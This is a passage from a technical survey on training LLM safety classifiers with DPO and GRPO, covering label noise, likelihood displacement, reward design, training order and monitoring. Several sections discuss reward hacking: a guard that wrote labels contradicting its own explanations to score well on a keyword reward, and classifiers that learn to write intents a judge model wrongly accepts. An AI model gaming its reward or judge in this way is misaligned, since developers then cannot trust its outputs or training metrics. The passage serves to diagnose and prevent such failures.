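Part of the problem is that developers often sample from the same prompts they used for SFT, and the model has already been trained on those answers. Keeping some labelled prompts out of SFT should produce more natural errors, as Mahajan and Rangaswamy did with their 790 posts. GuardReasoner's additional models serve a similar purpose, because each was trained on only part of the data. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which describes a guard for text and images, reuses errors that remain after a first round of DPO. When the trained model still prefers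 a wrong answer, that answer replaces the original rejected one for a second round.

Searching for the classifier's errors also finds mislabeled prompts. If the model classifies one of these correctly, the pair will reject the correct answer. This is worse than the same mistake in SFT because, as the two-label calculation shows, DPO keeps training the model toward the wrong label long after the model has switched to it. Strong disagreement between the model and the label also makes a prompt look like a useful error, even when the label is wrong.

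Liu and colleagues found evidence that this happens often in safety data. They asked three people to relabel benchmark items that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong. With the corrected labels, the largest model's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9. The annotators saw the model's verdict and explanation, which probably swayed them, so the true share of wrong labels is likely lower than the relabeling suggests. These were test items, but GuardReasoner's training sets come from similar sources.

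Requiring mixed outcomes offers some protection against wrong labels, because a model that is confident and right will contradict a wrong label in every sample, and the item drops out. The *DT-Guard* recipe would send such an item to SFT with the wrong label. To reduce that risk, *DT-Guard* had a large model check all labels beforehand, and sent proposed corrections to experts if the model gave the same answer three more times. In AIMS, a prompt on which the students disagreed could produce one pair that favours "harmful" and another that favours "safe". Dropping those prompts, or settling them by majority vote, would avoid this.

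### Balance, length and style

DPO will use any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers to lower its loss, including the label. If LE-DPO pairs had the same mix as the SFT model's errors on AIMS validation data, 64 of every 100 chosen answers would end in "harmful", and the model could lower its loss by flagging more inputs as harmful regardless of their content. Ferrao and colleagues therefore dropped pairs at random until half of the chosen answers ended in "harmful", which at that ratio would remove 28 of every 100 pairs. They published no comparison with unbalanced pairs, so the benefit of balancing is plausible but unproven.

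The number of pairs per prompt needs a limit as well. GuardReasoner uses one chosen and one rejected output per item, but DT-Guard makes several pairs when the wrong outputs differ. A prompt with ten pairs would have ten times the influence of a prompt with one. That could bias the classifier towards the kinds of prompt it fails most often, even if the labels were balanced.

Length is another possible shortcut. LE-DPO's outputs are about 44% longer than the SFT model's. The increase may be useful, because naming the harmful part of a request takes extra words, but the model may also have learned simply to write more. Comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers before training would show whether the pairs favor longer ones.

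In AIMS, a person wrote every chosen intent and a model wrote every rejected one, so the model being trained can lower the DPO loss by imitating human phrasing without getting better at interpreting the prompts. In GuardReasoner and DT-Guard, models wrote both answers, which removes this cue. A developer can check for shortcuts by removing the prompts and safety labels and training a simple text classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers. If it succeeds easily, the answers differ in style or length as well as in meaning. None of the safety classifier studies described here measures how much these shortcuts affect the final labels.

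### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 4 and that of the rejected answer by 10. With β at 0.3, the loss is 0.15, lower than the 0.20 in the first example, even though the chosen answer has become about 55 times less probable.

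Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The displacement is harmless if the lost probability goes to paraphrases of the chosen answer, but the probability can also go to answers with the opposite meaning. They demonstrated both outcomes with single-word answers, training each model on one prompt at a time. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and much of it went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

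The effect can be serious in chat models. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the problem to pairs whose answers are too similar inside the model, and measure this with a score called CHES:

CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖².

H_c is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, H_r is the same sum for the rejected answer, and ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ is their inner product. Pairs with higher scores have more similar answers and a greater risk of displacement. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

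*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO lowers the probability of chosen answers on test data as well as on the training pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss reduced that to 4.21%. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several groups have found that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics, where only a few answers are correct.

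All of this evidence comes from chat models and general language models. The classifier work described here does not report how the probability of the chosen answers changed. Liu and colleagues added the SFT loss to GuardReasoner's DPO stage to prevent what they call model collapse, which may have been the same problem.

The risk for a classifier depends on its output format. With a two-class head, the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1, so a wider gap always makes the correct label more probable. If a generative classifier outputs only a label, that label can lose probability to variants such as "Harmful" with a capital letter. This matters little if the application ignores capitalisation or compares only the scores of the two labels. The risk is greater for classifiers that also write intents. Both answers in an IF-DPO pair have the same label, much like the "No" and "Never" pair,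 so the lost probability could go to answers with the opposite label. This might contribute to IF-DPO's weak average, but nobody has tested it.

The simplest way to keep the chosen answers from losing probability during DPO is to add an SFT term to the loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) included this term in its chat-model experiments, and the chosen answers lost little probability. Switching to another version of DPO is less promising, since the same paper cites a comparison in which none of 20 variants beat the original. With any loss function, a developer should record the average log-probability of the chosen answers throughout training and inspect the model's outputs if that average falls.

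*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to make a small Portuguese chat model refuse harmful requests. In one, the model learned to separate chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly during training, but its generated replies did not change, even for prompts in the training set. A classifier could fail in the same way, so its developer should choose checkpoints by the labels it generates for validation prompts rather than by its accuracy on the preference pairs.

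## GRPO: designing the reward and reading the training run

DPO uses answers that the developer collected before training, so as the classifier improves, the rejected answers stop resembling its current mistakes. GRPO avoids this because it scores new answers from the classifier at every step. But the developer has to design the reward, and the classifier will learn anything that raises it, including behaviour the developer didn't want.

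### The objective and a worked group

For a prompt x, the classifier writes G rollouts, o_1 to o_G, which earn rewards R_1 to R_G. In the original version of GRPO, which DeepSeek published in 2024, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where mean(R) and std(R) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If 12 of the 16 rollouts in a group have the correct label and earn a reward of 1, and the other 4 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one has −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73.

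Training then maximises an objective that Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, use to train a guard on many different sets of safety rules:

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min[w_it · A_i, clip(w_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in rollout i, and w_it is the probability the current classifier gives token t, divided by the probability the classifier gave that token when it generated the rollout. The rationale, intent and label share one advantage because the reward scores the whole rollout.

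The clip function limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, a correct rollout stops raising a token's probability once that probability has grown by 20%, and a wrong rollout stops lowering it after a 20% fall. The ratio w_it starts at 1, so clipping only matters if the software makes several updates from the same rollouts.

The KL term penalises distance from the reference policy, but developers often make it very weak. Ferrao and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.001. If a token's probability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, their estimate of the KL divergence for that token is 0.19, so the penalty is about 0.0002, compared with advantages of around 1. Their low learning rate, 10⁻⁶, probably did more to keep the classifier near its starting point.

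GRPO needs far more computation than SFT or DPO. Each step in this work used 128 prompts and 2,048 rollouts, sampled at a temperature of 1.2. The team generated about 220,000 rollouts on eight H200 GPUs over ten passes through roughly 1,380 training annotations.

### Groups with identical rewards

If all 16 rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the weak KL term contributes to the gradient. Such groups become common as the classifier improves. If each rollout independently labels the prompt correctly with probability a, the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect labels is 1 − a^16 − (1 − a)^16.

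| Accuracy | Mixed groups | Mixed groups in a batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 124 |
| 90% | 81% | 104 |
| 95% | 56% | 72 |
| 99% | 15% | 19 |

Real data will usually contain fewer mixed groups than this, because some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose a classifier always gets 90% of prompts right and gets the other 10% right half the time. Its accuracy is 95%, but only about 10% of its groups are mixed, instead of 56%.

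Sampling more rollouts per prompt does not reduce the number of rollouts needed to get a mixed group. At 99% accuracy, groups of 32 are mixed 28% of the time, so getting one mixed group takes about 116 rollouts, compared with about 108 for groups of 16.

Another option is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards uniform groups and samples replacements until the batch is full. Ferrao and colleagues tried it on AIMS. Their reward gives zero to any rollout with a wrong label or an unreadable format, so many groups were all zeros. DAPO rejected whole batches, kept resampling until it reached the maximum number of generation rounds, and ended training early. The classifier still reached an average F1 of 0.824 on the five prompt benchmarks, compared with 0.836 for their best GRPO model.

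Their conclusion that GRPO handles these groups more robustly is only partly right. GRPO learns nothing from a uniform group either, but it still trains on the remaining mixed groups. The small dataset also makes DAPO's problem worse. If 15% of groups were mixed, filling a batch of 128 would take about 860 prompts, well over half of the AIMS training split. A developer with more data, smaller batches or a higher resampling limit might not have this problem.

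It may be simpler to filter the prompts once before training, by sampling from the starting model and removing most of the prompts it always gets right. The prompts it always gets wrong are worth checking, since some will have wrong labels and the model may later get others right some of the time. Ferrao and colleagues do not report trying such a filter.

### How the formula weights prompts and long answers

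Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups that are nearly uniform. The formulas in *RSafe* and Li et al. only subtract the mean. The table compares the two versions for groups of 16.

| Correct rollouts | Correct, mean only | Wrong, mean only | Correct, divided | Wrong, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94 | −0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
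| 12 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.06 | −0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

The first row matters most for safety data, where wrong labels are common. Suppose an annotator marked a harmless prompt "harmful" and the classifier disagrees in 15 of 16 rollouts. The one rollout that agrees is rewarded as correct. Its advantage is +3.87 with the division and +0.94 without it, so dividing makes the bad label about four times as influential. If all 16 rollouts disagreed, their rewards would be equal, so every advantage would be zero and the bad label would have no effect. SFT would train on the bad label in both cases.

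Dividing by the standard deviation helps the classifier learn from difficult prompts that it rarely gets right. Whether this outweighs the harm from wrong labels depends on how many of the rare successes are real, so subtracting only the mean is probably safer when labels are noisy. Training software may not use the formula in the paper a developer is following, so the setting is worth checking.

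The factor 1/|o_i| creates a second bias. Suppose two wrong rollouts, one with 50 tokens and one with 400, both have an advantage of −1.73. Each token's share of the advantage is −0.035 in the short rollout and −0.004 in the long one. GRPO therefore penalizes each token less in longer wrong answers and reinforces each token more in shorter correct ones. DAPO removes this difference by giving every token in the batch equal weight, although long rollouts then have more influence in total.

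### What the reward can check

A program can easily check whether a classifier's label is correct, so most rewards start with that check. They differ in what else they measure and how they combine the components.

| Source | Reward | Right format, wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| *RSafe* | α · format + (1 − α) · label | α |
| Li and colleagues | format × (α₁ · label + α₂ · category) | usually 0 |
| *YuFeng-XGuard* | 0.5 · label + 0.5 · category, minus 0.2 for a format error | usually 0 |
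| Ferrao and colleagues | format × label × length × intent | 0 |

*RSafe* rewards only the format and the label. Because the two rewards are added, a model that has had no SFT can learn the format even from rollouts with the wrong label. Once every rollout has the right format, the format reward α is the same across the group and cancels out of the advantage, so only the label affects the advantage.

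With only two possible labels, a classifier can often be right for a bad reason. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of good and bad rationales. The good ones lead to the correct label 90% of the time and the bad ones 50% of the time, so the mean reward is 0.7. In the version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, a bad rationale gets +0.3 when the label is correct and −0.7 when it is wrong, or −0.2 on average. Training therefore reinforces individual bad rationales that lead to lucky guesses, but discourages bad rationales over enough rollouts.

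A bad rationale that usually leads to the correct label is harder to get rid of. If 80% of the training prompts that mention scams are harmful, the rationale "this mentions a scam, so it is harmful" earns the full reward on 80% of them. The classifier can do well in training with this rationale and then flag every user who asks how to recognise a scam.

A reward for naming the right category makes guessing less effective on harmful prompts. If there are ten categories, a random guess is right one time in ten. The reward doesn't help with safe prompts, because their correct category is always "not applicable", so a classifier that outputs "safe" gets the category reward automatically.

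Li and colleagues retrained the *RSafe* recipe on their own data and report that their guard named the category with more than 45% higher accuracy. This is unsurprising because *RSafe* gets no reward for the category. They also started their guard with SFT on 1,383 examples and varied which safety rules appeared in its input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the category reward.

They also had to correct side effects of rewarding only the outcome. Some rollouts switched languages or repeated phrases, so the format check now covers both problems. The model still added long, low-quality text after its reasoning, so they halve the format reward when the whole output is at least 2.5 times as long as the reasoning. Because that limit is relative, a model could also meet it by making the reasoning longer.

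A short answer should earn a bonus only if its label is correct. Otherwise, in a group where every label is wrong, the rewards would differ only by length, and training would favour the shortest wrong answer. Multiplying the reward terms prevents this, because a wrong label makes the whole reward zero.

### Rewarding the intent

Ferrao and colleagues multiply four terms:

- The format term is 1 for a clean output, 0.5 for a few stray characters at the end, 0.1 for rambling or repetition, and 0 if the program cannot read the output.
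- The label term is 1 if the label matches the annotator's and 0 otherwise.
- The length term is 1 if the intent is between 50% and 150% as long as the human one, and 0.5 otherwise.
- The intent term is 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on whether the judge calls the intent a good, decent or bad match.

The next table shows this reward for four invented rollouts on the crime novelist's request for a fake bank clerk's message. It counts length in words and divides by the standard deviation. The human intent has 15 words, and the correct label is "harmful".

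| Intent and label | Length | Intent match | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if only the label counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a scam text that makes a bank customer reveal a PIN; harmful | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.69 | +0.58 |
| Get a scam text; harmful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.22 | +0.58 |
| Write a persuasive text for a crime novel; harmful | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.60 | +0.58 |
| Write a persuasive text for a crime novel; safe | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −1.73 |

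A label-only reward reinforces the third rollout as much as the first, even though the third misses the fraud. With the full reward, training discourages the third almost as strongly as the fourth. The full reward therefore strongly corrects the intent but does little to correct the label that follows a bad intent. This is sensible if good intents lead to good labels, but it makes training depend heavily on the judge.

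The extra terms also reduce the number of uniform groups. When all 16 labels are right, the intents usually still differ in quality, so the classifier can keep learning from prompts where a label-only reward would no longer provide a training signal.

To measure the benefit, Ferrao and colleagues trained a second classifier with only the format and label terms. Both classifiers had the same instructions and wrote reasoning, an intent and a label.

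| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | GRPO, format and label | GRPO, all four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 0.762 | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| XSTest | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.958 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| ToxicChat | 0.516 | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.761 | 0.798 | 0.809 |
| Mean | 0.749 | 0.818 | 0.836 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the simpler reward. Adding the length and intent terms raised the mean by another 0.018, with large gains on XSTest and ToxicChat and losses on WildGuardTest and AEGIS 2.0. XSTest and ToxicChat contain many harmless prompts with alarming words, so the intent reward seems to help mainly by reducing false alarms.

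Individual errors fit this pattern. GRPO with the full reward corrected 40 SFT errors that neither DPO method corrected, and most of these were false alarms. One was on a request, written in Portuguese and in capital letters, for a Python script that downloads YouTube videos. In other cases, the GRPO classifier described the intent in nearly the same way as the SFT classifier but gave the right label. However, it wrongly labelled the request with the cosmic dance cover story as safe, describing it as a request for "sensual, vivid descriptions".

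The 95% confidence intervals are 0.807 to 0.830 for the simpler reward and 0.824 to 0.847 for the full one. They overlap slightly, but if the two results were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. However, the intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't account for randomness in training. Repeated runs in the DPO experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.01. If GRPO varies as much, two runs with the same reward would differ by 0.018 or more about a fifth of the time. Ferrao and colleagues report one classifier per reward, so the intent reward is likely but not certain to help.

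They also added the length and intent terms at the same time, so the contribution of each is unknown. Training a classifier with the length term but no judge would help to separate their effects, and it would take much less compute. The judge has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the classifier, and it has to read nearly every rollout with a correct label.

### When the label contradicts the explanation

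Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward without getting better at the task the reward is meant to measure. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier called GuardAdvisor. The model writes a label and then an explanation, and the application adds both to the user's prompt as advice to the assistant.

The first reward compared keywords in the output with those in a reference answer. It rose to nearly 1.0 within six training steps. In one output, the classifier wrote that the prompt was harmless, then explained that it was harmful because the user wanted to find venues that serve alcohol without checking customers' ages. The reward detected the expected label but did not penalize the contradiction.

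Huang and colleagues replaced the keyword comparison with a judge model that gives a reward of 1 only if the output passes every check:

1. The output contains exactly one valid label.
2. The label matches the reference.
3. The explanation does not contradict the label or the reference explanation.
4. The explanation shares at least one substantive reason with the reference, and is not empty or generic.

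The judge's rewards were lower over the same six steps, so they left the classifier more room to improve. That is the only evidence for the change, because Huang and colleagues compare the rewards but not the accuracy of classifiers trained with each. Even without reward hacking, a reward near 1.0 is a problem because in nearly every group, every response then gets the same reward.

A program can do the first two checks with less compute than a language model and without judgment errors. The judge then needs to run only on the outputs that pass.

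The multiplied reward in the AIMS experiments blocks some of the same shortcuts. A good intent gets no reward if the label is wrong, and a correct label gets only a tenth of the full reward if the judge rejects the intent. The classifier can still learn to write intents that the judge wrongly accepts. For instance, the judge tolerates less specific intents, so the classifier might write vague but alarming ones. Ferrao and colleagues' claim that the multiplied reward prevents reward hacking is therefore too strong.

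### When the reward rises but the classifier gets worse

A classifier can also get a high reward without exploiting flaws in the reward function and still do badly on new data. When Huang and colleagues used similar harmless prompts for SFT and GRPO, the training reward became nearly perfect, but accuracy on harmless test prompts fell. They then added harmless prompts from datasets they had not used for SFT.

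| Training | Accuracy on harmless prompts | Accuracy on harmful prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.0% | 97.8% | 83.4% |
| GRPO with 1 new harmless dataset | 75.2% | 96.0% | 85.6% |
| GRPO with 7 new harmless datasets | 87.5% | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| The same, with balanced categories | 95.1% | 86.0% | 90.5% |

Going from one new dataset to seven raised accuracy on harmless prompts by 12 points but lowered it by almost as much on harmful ones, so it mostly made the classifier more lenient. Balancing the categories improved accuracy on both. The finished classifier still gets 14% of harmful prompts wrong, compared with 2% after SFT. The SFT version might be better for applications where missing harmful prompts is unacceptable.

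The test accuracies also depend on a judge that counted an answer as correct only if its explanation agreed with its label. GRPO had trained the classifier to meet a similar requirement, so part of the gain may come from more consistent explanations rather than more accurate labels. Scoring the labels alone would show how much of the gain comes from each.

### Label first or rationale first

GRPO can improve a label through the text before it. If the label comes first, rewarding it only adds noise to the rationale's training.

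For a classifier that outputs only a label, GRPO's gradient points in the same direction as SFT's but is usually smaller. Let p be the probability of the correct label, and measure each slope with respect to that label's log-odds. The SFT loss has a slope of size 1 − p. GRPO maximises the expected reward, which is p, and its slope is p(1 − p) if it only subtracts the mean reward. At p = 0.05, the SFT slope is 0.95 and the GRPO slope is about 0.05. GRPO is therefore much weaker than SFT on prompts that the classifier gets confidently wrong, because it rarely samples the correct label and has little to reinforce.

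*YuFeng-XGuard* reports the most direct test of order. The team trained one model with SFT on 2 million examples and another with SFT followed by GRPO on the same data, then tested each in both orders. Scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Label first, SFT | Label first, SFT and GRPO | Rationale first, SFT | Rationale first, SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 78.5 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
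| Replies | 80.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 80.9 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| Multilingual replies | 78.5 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 78.6 |
| Attack prompts | 93.7 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 94.1 |
| Attack replies | 83.8 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| Safe-completion prompts | 89.3 | 89.9 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Safe-completion replies | 53.9 | 54.9 | 53.2 | 54.8 |
| Mean | 79.3 | 79.7 | 78.0 | 80.2 |

GRPO raised the mean score by 2.2 points when the rationale came first and by 0.4 when the label came first. Much of the larger gain made up for a lower starting score, because after SFT alone, the model did worse on every test when it wrote the rationale first. The main recipe in *YuFeng-XGuard* trains the model to write the label first, so the SFT model may have had too little training on the other order.

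After GRPO, the rationale-first order led by only half a point on average, mostly because of multilingual prompts. The team decided that this did not justify the extra delay and released models trained without GRPO. That was reasonable for a classifier that has to answer with its first token. The larger gains on AIMS are consistent with this result, because the training set there was more than a thousand times smaller and the untrained model had much more to learn.

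### What to log during training

The average reward is a poor guide to progress by itself. If it rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the classifier may have become more accurate, or it may only have stopped adding stray characters to its output. A developer should record each term of the reward separately, along with the quantities below.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uniform groups, split into all right and all wrong | Either share keeps growing | The prompts are too easy, or some labels are wrong |
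| Share of outputs the program cannot read | It stays high after the first few steps | The starting model keeps using another format |
| Output length, for right and wrong answers separately | Wrong answers get longer | The length bias in the objective |
| Share of prompts labelled harmful | It moves away from the share in the training labels | The classifier is favouring one label |
| Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's next-token choices are | It falls early | Rollouts are becoming copies of each other |
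| Agreement between the judge and people on new rollouts | It falls while the reward rises | The classifier is exploiting the judge |

Some of these problems reinforce each other. When entropy falls, the 16 rollouts become more alike, so more groups are uniform and the classifier has less to learn from. When Ferrao and colleagues started GRPO from their SFT model, they saw both low entropy and unreadable outputs, and the reward stayed near zero for several passes over the data.

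The share of training prompts labelled harmful matters because a classifier can get a good reward by always giving the same label. If 70% of the prompts are harmful, always outputting "harmful" gets an average label reward of 0.7. Every output in a group also gets the same label reward, so that reward gives GRPO no signal to change the classifier's behaviour.

The judge needs some human checking during GRPO training. Ferrao and colleagues validated theirs on intents from the SFT model, but a classifier in GRPO training gradually learns to write intents that this particular judge scores highly. The most useful outputs to check are recent ones that the judge rated as good matches, since training reinforces those most. If a person rejects 5 out of 50, the true error rate could be from about 4% to 21%, so a sample of that size will reveal a judge that has become unreliable but not a small decline.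 A second judge from a different model family can score many more rollouts, and a growing gap between the two judges' scores is a good reason to pause training and read the outputs.

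## Choosing the starting model and the order of training stages

GRPO can only reinforce text that the model already writes at least occasionally, so an unsuitable starting model can stall the run. SFT and DPO depend less on the starting model because the developer supplies the right answers.

### Four starting points

Developers start from one of four kinds of model:

- A pretrained model has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, so it needs SFT before it can classify anything. The DeBERTa and Ettin encoders described earlier are of this kind.
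- An instruction-tuned model has had further training to answer requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can label prompts when told to, even before any safety training.
- A task checkpoint is a model that the developer has already fine-tuned on the labels for this task, such as the AIMS SFT model.
- An existing safety classifier, such as WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, comes from another developer, who chose its safety rules, labels and output format.

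Papers often call the starting model the "base model", although that term usually means a model that has only been pretrained. Ferrao and colleagues use it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model, and *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a finished safety classifier. Anyone copying a recipe needs to know the exact checkpoint, because a Llama model without instruction tuning, given the AIMS instructions for GRPO, might produce almost no output the scoring program could read.

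### Starting policy and reference policy

The starting policy is the checkpoint that DPO or GRPO trains. Developers usually use a frozen copy of it as the reference policy, but the two roles have different effects.

The DPO loss for every pair depends on the reference model. Ferrao and colleagues used their SFT model as both the starting model and the reference, so every pair began with a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. If they had used the original Llama model as the reference instead, the starting values would have depended on how SFT had changed the probabilities of the two answers. For example, if SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 12 and that of the rejected answer by 10, the pair would have begun with a loss of 0.44 and a weight of 0.35 at a β of 0.3. DPO would then have trained less on this pair, because the loss would already have included the preference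 gained during SFT.

In GRPO, the reference appears only in the KL penalty. Hoover and colleagues used the same weak penalty as Ferrao and colleagues, so the choice of reference probably made little difference in either study. The starting policy matters much more because it generates the first rollouts. GRPO software also keeps a snapshot of the model that generated the current batch, for use in clipping. Unlike the reference, this snapshot changes throughout training.

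### What happened when GRPO started from the SFT model

Early in their work, Ferrao and colleagues tried starting GRPO from the model they had fine-tuned on human intents and labels. Developers often run SFT first to teach the model the output format, but here SFT had taught it to write an intent and a label straight away, whereas the format required for GRPO began with a block of reasoning. The model kept its old format, which the scoring program could not read, so the reward stayed near zero for several passes over the data.

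Such a start can be slow. If the model wrote the reasoning block in one out of 1,000 rollouts, only about 22 of the roughly 22,000 rollouts in a full pass could receive any reward, and some of those would have the wrong label. The model can recover quickly once a few rollouts succeed, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives a single success in a group a large advantage even if its reward is small.

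The model's reasoning also had low entropy, which limited how many interpretations of a prompt it explored. Ferrao and colleagues therefore switched to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned the format and the reasoning together.

The run that started from the SFT model recovered when trained to completion. With the full reward, it reached a mean F1 of 0.826, compared with 0.836 for the run that started from the instruction-tuned model. The lower score is within the 95% confidence interval of the higher one, and the gap is no larger than the typical difference between repeated DPO runs.

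The experiment is therefore good evidence that a mismatched SFT model wastes training time, but weak evidence that it leads to a worse classifier. The run still scored 0.826, slightly higher than the best distilled student (0.822) and the GRPO classifier trained without the intent reward (0.818). It might have caught up completely with a few more passes.

### DynaGuard: SFT before GRPO

Hoover and colleagues ran SFT first and reported no such stall. Their classifiers, DynaGuard, read a conversation together with a list of rules written by the operator, such as "Do not give discounts", and decide whether the assistant broke any of them. They started from instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained them in two stages:

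1. They made one pass of SFT over 80,000 examples. Half came from their own dataset, DynaBench, and half from WildGuard, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0. A third of the examples, mixed in at random, had a rationale before the label.
2. They ran GRPO on 11,000 examples from the same mixture, with eight rollouts per prompt. Every rollout had a rationale and then a label.

The output's opening marker determines whether the finished model writes a rationale or answers directly. The 8-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 79.7 with rationales and 78.4 without.

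To test how much training on reasoning helps, the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on DynaBench data alone. F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | WildGuard | DynaBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 | 33.9 |
| SFT on 40,000 examples, labels only | 53.2 | 75.9 | 64.6 |
| SFT on 40,000 examples, some with rationales, then GRPO on 11,000 | 68.0 | 75.4 | 71.7 |

The two-stage recipe improved the model's score by 14.8 points on WildGuard but did not improve it on DynaBench. None of this training data covered the usual safety categories, so training on reasoning seems to have helped the model apply what it had learned to a different kind of rule. *Safety Through Reasoning* similarly found that, with SFT alone, rationales helped most on unfamiliar rules.

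However, the last row adds both rationales and GRPO, so the table does not show how much each contributed. Hoover and colleagues report no model trained with rationales but without GRPO, and none that skipped SFT and started GRPO from the instruction-tuned model. Their results show that SFT followed by GRPO can work well, but not that it works better than GRPO alone.

More SFT did not obviously make GRPO less effective. With a mixture of safety and DynaBench data, extending the SFT stage from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the mean from 72.0 to 73.2, although the DynaBench score rose by 5.1 points while the WildGuard score fell by 2.7. Extending the GRPO stage involved a similar trade-off. Validation performance levelled off at 11,000 examples, and further training improved results on DynaBench but worsened them on the safety data.

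### Whether a format mismatch explains the stall

The successful recipes are consistent with the idea that the AIMS run stalled because SFT and GRPO used different formats. DynaGuard was trained on thousands of examples in the GRPO format before GRPO began. *MobileGrail* (2026), which describes small guards for AI agents that operate phone apps, starts GRPO from a checkpoint fine-tuned on long reasoning. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format, an analysis followed by a verdict, for SFT and for a variant of GRPO. GSPR and GuardAdvisor also run SFT before GRPO.

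The two studies differ in more than format. Hoover and colleagues passed once over 80,000 examples, while Ferrao and colleagues allowed up to five passes over about 1,380. Repeating a small dataset could make a model's outputs less varied in any format, which might explain the low entropy better than the missing reasoning block. Using the same prompts in both stages is a less likely cause by itself, because the *YuFeng-XGuard* team did the same and GRPO still improved their classifier.

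Nobody appears to have tested the format explanation directly. Ferrao and colleagues have a suitable model, the Llama-3.1-8B student they distilled from a teacher's rationales, which writes reasoning, an intent and a label. They report no GRPO run starting from it. If the format was the problem, such a run should earn rewards from the first few steps, as long as the markers around the reasoning match. If the small SFT dataset was the problem, the outputs would be readable but too similar to each other.

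A developer can check for a format mismatch before training by sampling a few hundred outputs with the GRPO instructions and counting how many the scoring program can parse. If it can parse only a few, a short round of SFT in the new format will probably take less GPU time than learning the format during GRPO. For the 2-billion-parameter guard in *MobileGrail*, SFT took 2.2 hours on four GPUs and each GRPO update took about seven minutes on eight, so nine or ten updates used as much GPU time as all of SFT.

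### Building on an existing classifier

Starting from an existing classifier removes the need to teach general safety labels again, but new training could damage what the classifier already does well. Pham and colleagues tested for this with Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, which classifies prompts and replies. They wanted it to also judge records of agents using tools and apply rules supplied with the input.

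They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a model rewrite each one in other forms, which produced about 8,500 training texts. A request to leak private data, for example, might also appear as a long conversation, a log of an agent's actions or an exchange between several agents. They replaced text generation with a classification head and trained the whole model with SFT, adding a loss that pulls together the internal representations of texts that come from the same case and have the same label. They did not use GRPO.

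| Test | Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 9.8 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench (agent logs with rules) | 4.3 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench (conversations with rules) | 56.7 | 74.9 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| AEGIS 2.0, prompts | 76.9 | 75.9 |
| Mean of four reply tests | 77.8 | 77.5 |

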